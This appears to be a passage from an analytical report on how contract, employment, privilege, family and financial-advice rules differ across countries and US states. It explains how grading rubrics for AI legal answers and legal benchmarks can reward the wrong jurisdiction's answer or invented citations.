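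Article 1231-5 of the Civil Code lets French judges lower a manifestly excessive penalty or raise a derisory one, for companies as well as consumers. The parties cannot exclude this power, as a text from the Assemblée nationale (2017) restates. According to the legal-history site Criminocorpus, the 1804 code held parties to the agreed sum, and Parliament gave judges the power to change it only in 1975, so a French lawyer in 1974 would probably have told the factory to expect the full €500,000.

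The common-law rule has critics within common-law countries. *The Future of Agreed Sums Payable upon Breach of an Obligation* (2011) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who asked why courts should review an agreed sum payable on breach for reasonableness when they do not review other contract terms that way.

### Specific performance

Specific performance is a court order that a party do what it promised instead of paying damages. English and American judges treat it as an exception for cases where money would not be enough. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a court may order delivery if the goods are unique or "in other proper circumstances". If a seller fails to deliver a thousand ordinary office chairs, the buyer normally buys them elsewhere and claims the extra cost.

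In Germany, section 241(1) entitles the buyer to the chairs themselves. Section 275 limits this right, for example when delivery is impossible or would cost the seller grossly more than it is worth to the buyer. The American advice could harm a German buyer because, under section 281, a buyer who wants damages instead of delivery must usually first give the seller a reasonable deadline. A buyer who orders replacements at once may have to bear the extra cost, unless the seller has definitively refused to deliver or another exception applies.

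French law also treats performance as an ordinary remedy. Under article 1221, a creditor who has given formal notice can demand performance unless it is impossible or its cost to the debtor is manifestly disproportionate to the creditor's interest in it. A 2018 law reserved the cost defence for debtors who act in good faith.

The difference remains even when both systems apply the same law. The UN sales convention lets a buyer demand delivery, but under article 28 a court need not order delivery if it would not do so for a similar sale under its own law. The right advice therefore depends on whether the buyer sues in Chicago or Munich, even when the same law governs the sale in both places.

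The gap is smaller in practice than in the rules. A German company that needs chairs by Monday will also prefer to set a short deadline and buy elsewhere rather than wait for a judgment.

### Emails to the company's own lawyer

Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer from courts and investigators. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to a company's in-house lawyers. Upjohn, a drug maker, suspected that its foreign subsidiaries had paid government officials, and its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire. The tax authorities demanded the replies. The court protected the replies because the employees had written to the lawyer, on their superiors' instructions, so that the company could get legal advice. The authorities could still question the employees about the underlying facts.

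In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU Court of Justice held that privilege did not protect two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer, because an employee depends too heavily on the employer to count as independent. The ruling applies to the European Commission's competition investigations, where privilege covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. An American company that follows *Upjohn* and asks its general counsel to investigate a suspected European cartel could create documents that the Commission can use against it.

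This dispute also divides countries within each family. The lawyer in *Akzo* belonged to the Dutch bar, and the Netherlands, a civil-law country, supported the company's argument alongside Ireland and the United Kingdom. Dutch courts recognise privilege for in-house lawyers who belong to the bar if their employer guarantees their independence. German criminal procedure gives outside lawyers the right to refuse to testify but generally denies it to in-house lawyers. England protects in-house lawyers' advice but interprets "client" more narrowly than *Upjohn* does. Since a Court of Appeal ruling in 2003, ordinary employees' replies to the company's lawyers may fall outside the privilege unless the company is preparing for litigation.

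France traditionally gave in-house lawyers no privilege. Parliament voted to change this in 2023, but the Constitutional Council struck out the provision because it did not belong in the justice bill that contained it. Legislators then took up separate bills to protect certain written legal opinions in civil, commercial and administrative matters, but not in criminal or tax cases. A rubric criterion for France therefore has to specify the kind of proceeding and the date, and an adviser must check which rules were in force when the lawyer wrote the opinion.

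### When the form of an answer loses points

A criterion can also favour one legal family by rewarding its style. American law students learn to present an analysis as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC), and to name the controlling precedent, the ruling that binds the court in question. German students write an expert opinion that starts with a possible claim and the code section behind it, then tests each condition in a fixed order. French students often build a syllogism from a legal rule, the facts and a conclusion.

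These formats are similar enough that a lenient judge model might accept a German opinion as IRAC. Requiring controlling precedent does more damage. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the right conclusion, 4 for the right rule, 3 for citing controlling precedent and 3 for IRAC order. A sound German opinion on the failed negotiations that relies on sections 241, 280 and 311 might earn points only for its conclusion and rule, scoring 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The same opinion with IRAC headings and an invented case could score 1.00 if the judge model checks only whether the answer cites a precedent. Training on those scores would favour the answer with the invented case.

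A German lawyer would still want to see case law in that opinion, because the code does not specify when a party may break off negotiations. A fairer criterion would require the sources that a court in the relevant jurisdiction would rely on.

Civil-law graders can have the opposite bias. Fan and colleagues tuned their judge model's instructions to reward the structure of Zurich professors' model answers and to penalise false or incorrect statute citations. Under those instructions, an answer built on comparisons with earlier cases might lose points even if it reached the right result. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) observe in *TW-LegalBench* that tests based on American law often require a model to compare new facts with precedents, while civil-law exams mostly require it to apply a statute.

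### Mixed systems and the convergence dispute

Some jurisdictions, such as Scotland, combine common law and civil law. Scottish private law has civil-law roots, and a creditor there is normally entitled to performance, unlike in England. When the supermarket chain Safeway closed a shop in Sheffield despite a lease that required it to stay open, the House of Lords held in 1997 that the landlord could claim only damages. In 2000 Scotland's highest civil court upheld an order to keep a Safeway open under a similar lease. On contractual penalties, however, Scottish courts take much the same approach as English ones.

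Louisiana has a civil code within a common-law country. Its courts must generally order a seller to deliver if the buyer asks, and may modify damages agreed in a contract only if they are so unreasonable that they offend public policy. But its companies have an American-style privilege for communications with their in-house lawyers. Quebec's Civil Code requires good faith from the moment an obligation arises and lets courts reduce abusive penalties, while much of its public law comes from the common law. A criterion that specifies only "common law" or "civil law" would give the wrong answer to some questions in both places.

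Scholars disagree about how deep the divide goes. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, in *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, recommend comparing how legal systems solve the same practical problem instead of the names of their doctrines. They presume that developed systems often reach similar results by different routes. Pierre Legrand replied in *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging* (1996) that similarities in rules and results are superficial. In his view, common-law and civil-law lawyers have different mentalities, so even identical words mean different things to them.

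The Walfords' case fits Zweigert and Kötz well, because the sums in London and Paris are similar even though the legal routes differ. The case of the late machine does not fit, because the factory receives €40,000 under one law and €500,000 under the other. Their method is still the more useful one for a rubric, because a client cares about the result and a reviewer can check it for each question. Their presumption that results will be similar is a poor substitute for that check. Legrand's argument matters most for style criteria and translated criteria, where a reviewer trained in the other legal family may not notice what has changed.

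### How models perform on Swiss and Taiwanese law

Fan and colleagues collected 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023. They used 2,541 questions with written answers to test 35 models. Three judge models graded each answer against a professor's solution, and the lowest grade counted. Three legal experts also graded a sample of 50 answers. For each expert, the judge models' lowest grade was closer than the expert's own grade to the average of the other two experts' grades in at least 34 of the 50 cases.

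GPT-5 scored highest, with 70.2 out of 100, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 10. Stronger models have since been released. On average, models scored lower on Swiss law than on international law or general subjects such as legal history, and lower in German than in English.

The test cannot separate the effect of Swiss law from that of the German language, because only 9 of the 1,596 Swiss questions are in English. It also does not compare matched common-law and civil-law questions. Models also received the name of the course, which often revealed the relevant law.

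The Taiwanese test covers a civil-law system with strong German and Japanese influences. Chen, Yeh and colleagues tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions, 117 essay questions and 535 criminal cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 76.7% correctly.

Two judge models graded the essays using the official scoring rubrics. Five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, but none reached the much higher one for judges and prosecutors. The comparison with human candidates is rough because people graded the candidates' essays. The rubric points are a clearer measure. GPT-5 fully met 166 of the 580 points and left out 185 entirely.

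Models did worst when they had to name the statutes that applied to a criminal case. The most accurate, a small model trained on Taiwanese material, got 9.9% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.7%. About 24% of Claude's citations were to provisions that do not exist, and 70% were to real provisions that did not apply. The test was demanding because the researchers extracted citations down to the paragraph and item. But a code-based opinion depends on such citations, so good general reasoning cannot make up for these errors.

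All 13 models failed the same inheritance question. A widower gave one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop, then died leaving 3 million in cash. Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code treats the money for the shop as an advance on the inheritance, but not the money for studying. The estate to divide is therefore 4.5 million, or 2.25 million per son, so the student receives 2.25 million of the cash and the shopkeeper receives 750,000. Eleven models gave the student 1.5 million, which results from either ignoring both gifts or counting both.

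When the researchers translated the 2024 multiple-choice questions into English, GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy rose on some Taiwanese statutes modelled on American ones, such as the law on officials' property declarations, and fell on rules with local numerical thresholds, including those in the tax codes.

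## Rules that differ between states and regions of one country

The governing law often depends on the state or region as well as the country. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each contain several legal systems, and a question about a job or a divorce can have opposite answers in different parts of the same country.

### Federal and state law in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Bankruptcy, patents, copyright and immigration are federal matters. The states make most of the law on contracts, property, families, inheritance and personal injury. Congress and the states both regulate employment and investments. Congress sets a national minimum wage, but a state can set a higher one, and some states add their own rules for brokers and annuity sellers. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Where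 no federal law applies, a federal judge hearing a contract dispute has to use state law, as the Supreme Court held in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* in 1938.

### A one-year non-compete in four states

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Suppose a saleswoman at a software company earns a base salary of $150,000 and signed a contract with a one-year non-compete in early 2026. A rival now offers her a job, and she asks a chatbot whether the clause binds her. She works in the same state as her employer and has never owned part of the business.

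| State | Does the clause bind her? | A sound criterion for that state |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | States that the clause is void under California law, however narrow it is |
| Minnesota | No | States that Minnesota law voids the clause because she signed it after June 2023 |
| New York | Perhaps | States that a New York court will enforce the clause only if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interest requires, causes her no undue hardship and does not harm the public |
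| Florida | Probably | States that a Florida court must normally keep her out of the new job if her salary and her agreement meet the conditions of the state's 2025 act |

California voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", with exceptions such as the sale of a business (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*). An employer that tries to enforce a void clause commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). Vaquill AI's *California Non-Compete Section 16600* (2026) quotes the section 16600 ban from the legislature's website as of October 6, 2026.

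Minnesota also has a ban, but it covers only agreements signed on or after July 1, 2023, whatever the employee's pay (Barry, Sivitz and Bonfanti, 2023, *Minnesota's Non-Compete Ban Becomes Effective July 1, 2023*). A colleague who signed the same clause a month earlier would need a different answer, because Minnesota courts judge older clauses by whether they are reasonable. Minnesota's ban also leaves out promises not to solicit the employer's customers (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Covenants Not to Compete Void in Employment Agreements*), whereas California's Supreme Court struck down a promise of that kind in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* in 2008. The criterion "States that she may have to leave her old customers alone" is therefore fair if she works in Minneapolis but doubtful if she works in Los Angeles.

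New York has no statute that settles the question. Its courts apply the three-part test in *BDO Seidman v. Hirshberg* (vLex), a 1999 decision about an accountant who left his firm. They start out sceptical of such clauses. In *Gilman & Ciocia, Inc. v Randello* (New York Courts), an appeals court called them "disfavored" and rejected one that was broader than the employer needed. The saleswoman's lawyer would want to know what the employer is trying to protect and whether a year is longer than necessary to protect it.

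New York could still join the states that ban non-competes. The governor vetoed a broad ban in late 2023, according to the New York Law Journal's *The Legislative Battle Over Non-Competes is Far From Over*. Cronin, Small and Whitman (2026) report in *Employment Updates from the End of New York's 2026 Legislative Session* that a narrower bill passed the state Senate in 2026 but never reached a vote in the Assembly, and that it may return in 2027. The bill would exempt highly paid employees, so it might not help the saleswoman.

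### Florida's two statutes

Florida's 2025 CHOICE Act, by contrast, allows non-competes of up to four years. The Florida Senate's *Covered noncompete agreements* (2025) requires the employer to give the employee at least seven days to consider the agreement and to tell her in writing that she may consult a lawyer. The employee must also acknowledge in writing that the job will give her confidential information or customer relationships.

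If the employer meets these conditions and asks for a preliminary injunction, the court must grant it. The injunction keeps the saleswoman out of the new job while the case continues. She can have it lifted only by proving one of a few facts with clear and convincing evidence, for instance that the new company does not compete in the area named in the agreement. The employer does not have to show a legitimate business interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Makes It Easier to Stop Employees Competing After Leaving*. The saleswoman can still raise ordinary contract defences, according to Jimerson Birr's *How Florida's CHOICE Act Reshaped Non-Compete Enforcement* (2026).

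The act covers only well-paid workers. Under the Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2025), her salary must exceed twice the mean wage of the county where the employer has its principal place of business. The act covers her if that county's mean wage is $70,000, which makes the threshold $140,000, but not if it is $80,000, which makes the threshold $160,000. Knowing that Florida law applies is therefore not enough to tell whether she is covered. Bonuses and commissions don't count towards the threshold, so a colleague with a $100,000 base and $80,000 in commissions would fall outside the act in both counties.

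Employees outside the act come under an older statute, the Florida Senate's *Valid restraints of trade or commerce* (2024). The employer must prove that it has a legitimate business interest and that the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect it. Unless trade secrets are at stake, the court presumes that six months or less is reasonable and that more than two years is not. No presumption applies to a one-year restriction. The court may not consider the hardship to the employee, and it must narrow an excessive clause instead of throwing it out. The saleswoman might well lose under this statute too, but her employer would have more to prove.

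Anyone writing a criterion could easily get the act's start date wrong. Mondaq's *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law* gives July 1, 2025, the date written into the act, but the act did not become law until July 3, without the governor's signature. The official note to the statute gives August 15, 2025, as the effective date under the state constitution.

### The federal ban that never took effect

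The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to set one national rule for non-compete agreements. Its 2024 rule would have banned new non-competes from September 4 of that year and made most existing ones unenforceable, except those of senior executives. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August 2024, holding that the agency had exceeded its authority. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and on February 12, 2026, it removed the rule from the federal code, according to its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026).

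Articles from the spring of 2024 describe the ban on non-competes as imminent, so a model or a criterion writer that relies on them could tell employees in every state that they are free to leave. Congress has not passed a ban either. A bill introduced on October 22, 2026, would ban non-competes for workers below an income limit, reportedly $100,000 a year, but it had received no hearing or vote as of October 24, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026).

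State courts are also still changing how noncompete law applies. On November 5, 2026, Colorado's Court of Appeals ruled that the state's newer noncompete penalties apply to agreements that predate them, according to Littler's *Colorado Extends Noncompete Penalties to Older Agreements*.

### A Florida answer under a California rubric

Suppose a California employment lawyer writes a rubric for the saleswoman's question, which does not name a state. A model produces three answers. The first is right for Florida, where a court will probably enforce the clause, so she should negotiate a release before accepting the job. The second is right for California. The third explains that the result depends on the state and asks where she works. All three include advice to protect her employer's trade secrets, which is good in any of the four states.

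| Criterion | Weight | Florida answer | California answer | Asks for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the clause is void | +10 | – | met | – |
| States that the employer breaks the law by trying to enforce it | +5 | – | met | – |
| Reminds her to protect trade secrets | +3 | met | met | met |
| States that a court will probably enforce the clause | −8 | met | – | – |
| **Score (total ÷ 18)** | | **−0.28** | **1.00** | **0.17** |

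The average is 0.30, so training on this group would make the California answer more likely and the other two less likely, including the one that asks for the state.

The mistake would harm a Floridian more than a Californian. If she relies on the California answer and resigns, a Florida court may have to bar her from the new job and the rival from employing her. She may also have to pay her old employer's legal fees, because the CHOICE Act awards fees to whichever side wins. A Californian who relies on the Florida answer gives up a job or bargains for a release she doesn't need.

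PRBench's tasks span 47 US jurisdictions. Naming the state in a question would settle which rules the rubric should apply, but the model would still not learn how to answer a user who leaves the state out.

### When the employee crosses a state line

If the saleswoman moves, her state may also be a poor guide to which law applies. Florida's act applies to people who mainly work in Florida, whatever law their contract names. It also applies if the employer has its principal place of business there and the contract chooses Florida law. California treats a void non-compete as unenforceable wherever the employee signed it. Someone who leaves a job in Miami for a rival in San Francisco can therefore fall under both statutes, which require opposite results.

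In *Florida Doubles Down on Non-Competes as Florida CHOICE Act Becomes Law*, Morrison Foerster considers it unclear which state's law would prevail and points to *DraftKings v. Hermalyn*. In that case, an executive left the betting company DraftKings for a rival in California despite a one-year non-compete with a Massachusetts choice-of-law clause. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld a nationwide order against him that included California.

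New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Brown & Brown v. Johnson* (2015), refusing to apply the Florida law specified in an employment contract. Florida bars judges from considering hardship to the employee, while New York requires them to consider it (New York Appellate Digest, 2015). The holding covered a promise not to solicit customers, so it does not settle how a court would treat a full non-compete (Cahill, *New York Court of Appeals*, 2015). Useful clarifying questions would therefore cover where she works, where she plans to work, where her employer has its main office and which law the contract specifies.

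### Recording a call and dividing savings

Suppose a client wants to record a phone call with her financial adviser without telling him. Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2511) lets a participant record a call unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrongful act. New York's Penal Law also requires only one participant's consent. Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and recording one secretly can lead to a fine or jail.

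The federal statute on recording calls does not override California's stricter one. The criterion "States that she may record because she is taking part in the call" therefore summarizes federal law accurately, but someone in Los Angeles who relied on it could break state law.

*Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) involved a conflict between state laws on recording calls. Brokers in Atlanta had secretly recorded calls with clients in California, as Georgia law allowed. California's Supreme Court held that California law governed and that the clients could seek an order against future secret recording. It refused them damages for past calls because the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

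The amount each spouse receives in a divorce can depend on the state. Suppose a couple has $600,000 in savings, all from wages earned during the marriage, and no agreement about how to divide them. Under sections 760 and 2550 of California's Family Code, the savings are community property, which spouses own together, and the court must normally divide them equally, giving each spouse $300,000. Under section 236 of New York's Domestic Relations Law, the judge must divide marital property fairly after considering factors such as the length of the marriage and each spouse's prospects. That could mean $300,000 each, or $360,000 for one spouse and $240,000 for the other.

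Grouping the states by type can still produce a wrong criterion. Texas also has community property, but section 7.001 of its Family Code requires a "just and right" division, which need not be equal. A criterion that requires an equal split between spouses in "community-property states" would be wrong in Texas.

### Provinces, nations and member states

The law on the 16-year-old's website membership differs within the United Kingdom. In London, she is a minor, and the seller generally cannot enforce the contract against her unless it was for something she needed. In Edinburgh, the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991 has given her the power to make contracts since her sixteenth birthday. Until she turns 21, she can ask a court to set the contract aside, but only if a reasonably prudent adult would not have made it and it seriously harms her interests. A rubric criterion that applied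 a single "UK law" rule to her contract could not be correct in both cities.

The answer to the saleswoman's question varies within Canada. Ontario's Employment Standards Act has banned most employee non-competes since October 2021, with exceptions for top executives and the sale of a business. Article 2089 of Quebec's Civil Code allows non-competes if they are in writing and limited in time, place and type of work to what the employer needs. Article 2095 stops an employer from relying on the clause if it dismissed her without a serious reason, so an answer for Montreal should ask how the job ended. Knowing only that she works in Ontario can also mislead, because federal labour law governs employees of the large banks, so the provincial ban does not protect a bank employee in Toronto.

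The European Union has a similar difficulty with directives. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws, unlike a regulation such as Rome I, which applies directly. Directive 2019/771 on consumer sales makes sellers responsible for faults that were present at delivery and appear within two years, and lets member states choose a longer period. Germany kept two years and Spain chose three. If a hidden manufacturing fault stops a washing machine after 30 months, a buyer in Madrid can still claim against the shop, while a buyer in Berlin is normally too late. The rubric criterion "States that EU law gives two years" describes the minimum correctly, but an answer written to meet it would lead the Spanish buyer to give up a valid claim.

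### Uniform laws

The states have removed some of these differences by adopting model statutes. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint, has drafted such statutes since 1892. Its most successful is the Uniform Commercial Code, which it produces with the American Law Institute. Every state except Louisiana has adopted the Code's article on sales of goods. A buyer of office chairs therefore has much the same basic remedies in Illinois and Wisconsin, and a rubric criterion about those remedies would be right in nearly every state.

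The code's details vary more. Its standard text gives a buyer four years from delivery to sue over defective goods. Illinois kept that period, but Wisconsin changed it to six years. If the buyer sues over defects in the chairs five years after delivery, the claim is normally too late under Illinois law but in time under Wisconsin law. On some points the drafters offered states a choice. Section 2-318 has three versions of the rule on who, apart from the buyer, can sue over a defective product. The narrowest covers the buyer's household and guests, while the broadest can include a company.

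Outside commercial law, the objection is much weaker. The commission published a Uniform Marital Property Act in 1983, but only Wisconsin adopted it. It published a model act on non-competes in 2021, but California, Minnesota, New York and Florida kept their own rules. Uniform laws spread most easily where businesses want the same rule everywhere. Family and employment law involve deeper political disagreements, and ordinary users are likely to ask a chatbot for help with these subjects.

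### Are models less accurate for some states?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) reported that models of the time invented more answers about trial courts than about the Supreme Court, and that their accuracy varied between regional appeals courts. Developers have long since replaced those models, and more recent tests give less direct evidence about individual states.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested whether models could format legal citations. They correctly formatted 60.2% of citations to printed federal statutes and 46.6% of those to printed state statutes. A likely reason is that each state publishes its laws in its own way. Formatting is a separate skill from knowing the law, so this gap shows only that differences between states make one legal task harder.

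*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) comes closer to substantive law, with questions about unemployment rules in all 50 states. The best system, a statute-search tool called STARA, reached 83% accuracy, ahead of commercial tools from Westlaw and Lexis. An average over 50 states does not show which states the errors occur in. Accuracy may be lower for small states, because they produce fewer court decisions for models to learn from. A direct test would be to pose the saleswoman's question 50 times, changing only the state.

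The researchers also found errors in the test's answer key, which came from the US Department of Labor. They checked STARA's apparent mistakes against the state codes and found that many were real provisions the department had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's measured accuracy to 92%, which means about half of the apparent errors were errors in the key. A training rubric built from that key would have penalised a model for correctly identifying those provisions.

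## Fiduciary, best-interest and suitability duties in financial advice

Financial advisers' duties to their clients also vary by jurisdiction, and in the United States they depend on the adviser's licence and the product as well. Suppose a client has 100,000 in her local currency to invest for ten years, and her adviser is choosing between two funds. Both fit her risk profile, meaning the losses she can afford and is willing to bear, and both earn 5% a year before fees. Fund A charges 1.5% a year and pays the adviser a commission, while Fund B charges 0.3% and pays the adviser nothing.

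Subtracting each fee from the yearly return gives her final balance:

$$\text{A: } 100{,}000 \times 1.035^{10} \approx 141{,}000 \qquad \text{B: } 100{,}000 \times 1.047^{10} \approx 158{,}000$$

Fund A leaves her about 17,000 worse off than fund B, and would have to earn 6.2% a year before fees to match it. The applicable rules determine whether the adviser may still recommend fund A and keep the commission.

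### Three standards

A suitability standard requires a recommended product to fit the client's needs, means and risk tolerance, but not to be the best or cheapest available. Both funds fit this client, so the adviser may recommend either under a plain suitability standard.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest. It applies to the relationship between adviser and client, so it can continue after a sale. A fiduciary who recommends a fund that pays them a commission needs a reason related to the client, and must also deal with the conflict of interest that the commission creates.

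A best-interest standard requires a recommendation to serve the client's interest, but regulators define the details differently. Some versions come close to a fiduciary duty, while others add little more than disclosure to a suitability standard. The criterion "acts in the client's best interest" therefore gives a judge model very little guidance. Its writer has to specify whether the adviser must consider cheaper products, whether disclosing a commission is enough, and whether the adviser must keep monitoring the investment.

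### Advisers and brokers in the United States

American law distinguishes investment advisers, who usually charge a fee for continuing advice, from brokers, who usually earn commissions on trades. Advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act does not define this fiduciary duty, so the main official account is the *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

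It divides the duty into care and loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to ask about the client's finances, experience and goals, investigate the investment, and reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

Under this duty, the SEC allows an adviser to recommend a more expensive product over similar ones if the adviser reasonably concludes that other factors outweigh the cost. For example, an expensive private equity fund might add a useful type of asset to the portfolio of an experienced client with a high tolerance for risk. Choosing the cheapest fund without considering anything else would also breach the duty. An adviser who prefers fund A therefore has to find a benefit to this client worth about 17,000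 over ten years, and cannot count the commission.

Brokers come under a newer rule, Regulation Best Interest, which they have had to follow since June 2020. When they recommend a security to a retail customer, meaning a person investing for herself or her household, they may not place their own interests ahead of hers. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* (2023), a broker satisfies this general obligation only by meeting four component obligations. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, explains them:

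| Obligation | What it requires for fund A |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell her in writing, by the time of the recommendation, about the material fees and the commission |
| Care | Understand the fund's risks, rewards and costs, and reasonably believe that recommending it is in her best interest |
| Conflict of interest | Have written policies that limit the incentive to sell fund A for the commission |
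| Compliance | Have and enforce written policies for following the whole regulation |

Under the care obligation, the broker should consider reasonably available alternatives that their firm offers. If the firm does not sell fund B, the broker can meet the obligation without considering it, although the firm may have to disclose that it offers a limited range of products. A criterion that requires a comparison with fund B could therefore be right for an American broker whose firm sells the fund but too strict for another in the same city whose firm does not.

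A broker also has no duty to monitor the account after the sale unless the broker and client agree to it, whereas an investment adviser with a continuing client relationship generally does. The criterion "Offers to review the fund each year" therefore describes part of the adviser's job but an optional service for the broker.

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body under SEC oversight, has an older suitability rule, Rule 2111. It requires a broker to reasonably believe that a product suits at least some investors, that it suits the particular customer, and that a series of trades is not excessive. Since 2020 the rule has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, but it still applies if the 100,000 belongs to a small company investing its spare cash. FINRA has long interpreted suitability as barring brokers from putting their own interests first,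 though not as requiring them to recommend the least expensive product.

SEC staff hold that the broker's and the adviser's standards "generally yield substantially similar results", according to Armstrong Teasdale's *SIFMA Evolving Standards of Care Outline* (2024). That seems right for a one-off choice between two funds that the firm sells, because both standards require the professional to weigh cost against a real benefit. But the wording still leaves brokers more room. They must make recommendations "without placing" their own interests ahead of the customer's, according to *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary of the final rule by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. The SEC did not adopt the stricter requirement that brokers act "without regard to" their own interests, a phrase Congress had used in a 2010 law.

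### Massachusetts, retirement money and annuities

Massachusetts did adopt the stricter phrase in its 2020 rule, which gives brokers a fiduciary duty when they make recommendations and requires them to advise without regard to anyone's interest but the customer's. They must avoid conflicts where they reasonably can, eliminate or reduce the rest, and disclose those that matter. Disclosure alone does not satisfy the duty of loyalty. The rule does not ban commissions, but brokers may not let them influence which funds they recommend.

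William Galvin, the state official who wrote the rule, used it against the trading app Robinhood in December 2020. He accused the company of using lists of popular stocks and game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade. Robinhood sued, arguing that Galvin had exceeded his authority and that Regulation Best Interest overrode the state rule. A lower court agreed with the first argument, but in 2023 the state's highest court rejected both in the case usually called *Robinhood v. Galvin*. It interpreted the federal regulation as allowing stricter state rules. Robinhood settled the following year for $7.5 million.

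Other rules can apply if the client's 100,000 is in a workplace retirement plan. The Labor Department decides who counts as a fiduciary under ERISA, the federal pension law. In 2024 it issued a rule that would have covered many more brokers and insurance agents, including some who advised a client only once. Industry groups sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule that July and struck it down in March 2026, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). On March 18 the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from the federal code and said it had no current plans for another.

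A five-part test from 1975 again determines who is a fiduciary under ERISA. A person becomes one by giving investment advice on a regular basis, under a mutual agreement, as the primary basis for investment decisions, and in light of the plan's particular needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*. The "regular basis" requirement matters most here because many Americans get advice about their pension savings only once, when they leave a job and move the money into an individual account. The Labor Department had argued that such a recommendation could count as the start of a regular relationship, but courts disagreed and the department withdrew that interpretation, Groom Law Group reports. A broker who tells a client once to move her savings into fund A will therefore usually not be an ERISA fiduciary, but Regulation Best Interest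 still applies because it covers recommendations to move retirement money.

"Best interest" has yet another meaning in sales of annuities, which are insurance contracts that can pay a regular income. The states regulate insurance, and their regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, revised its model rule on annuity sales in 2020. All 50 states have now adopted standards of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government. The model rule requires the seller to act in the consumer's best interest, but this duty does not create a fiduciary relationship. Commissions do not count as a material conflict of interest under the rule, although the seller must disclose how the insurer pays for the sale.

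If a client buys fund A inside an annuity, the seller has to disclose the commission but does not have to manage it as a conflict. If the same client buys fund A directly from a Boston broker, the commission is a conflict that the broker cannot resolve just by disclosing it. An American expert who writes "best interest" in a criterion may have either rule in mind.

### The European Union

The European Union's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has two tests for protecting retail clients. An adviser who recommends a fund must assess suitability, which requires finding out the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. A firm that carries out a client's order for a complex product without advising her must assess appropriateness, which involves only her knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate,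 the firm must warn her but may still sell it. The firm can skip both tests for many simple funds that a client picks herself.

The European suitability test requires more than a plain American one. A 2017 implementing regulation requires the adviser to assess whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, expects firms to be able to justify choosing the more expensive of two equivalent products. A fund may therefore pass a plain suitability test in the United States but fail in Frankfurt if the adviser cannot explain why an equivalent fund would not meet the client's needs.

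An adviser who claims to be independent may not keep the commission. Other advisers may keep it if it improves the quality of the service, does not interfere with their duty to act in the client's interest, and is clearly disclosed to the client beforehand. The Netherlands has banned commissions on retail investment advice since 2014. Fund A can therefore pay an adviser in Frankfurt but not one in Amsterdam, although both work under the same directive.

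The European Commission proposed its Retail Investment Strategy in May 2023 to tighten these rules. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on December 18, 2025, and the governments endorsed the final text in June 2026, according to Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). The investor-protection directive in the package would have required firms to compare products with similar ones to show value for money. It would also have changed the tests for commissions and let member states ban them, according to a briefing by the law firm Linklaters.

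Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286 in November 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*, although its approval had looked like a formality. Members opposed it for opposite reasons. The Social Democrat René Repasi objected that it overloaded consumers with information and lacked the ban on commissions that the European Commission had originally wanted. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to new layers of regulation. Industry also opposed the text. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, quotes the fund managers' association EFAMA as warning that cross-border sellers would face "as many de facto regimes as there are supervisors willing to legislate".

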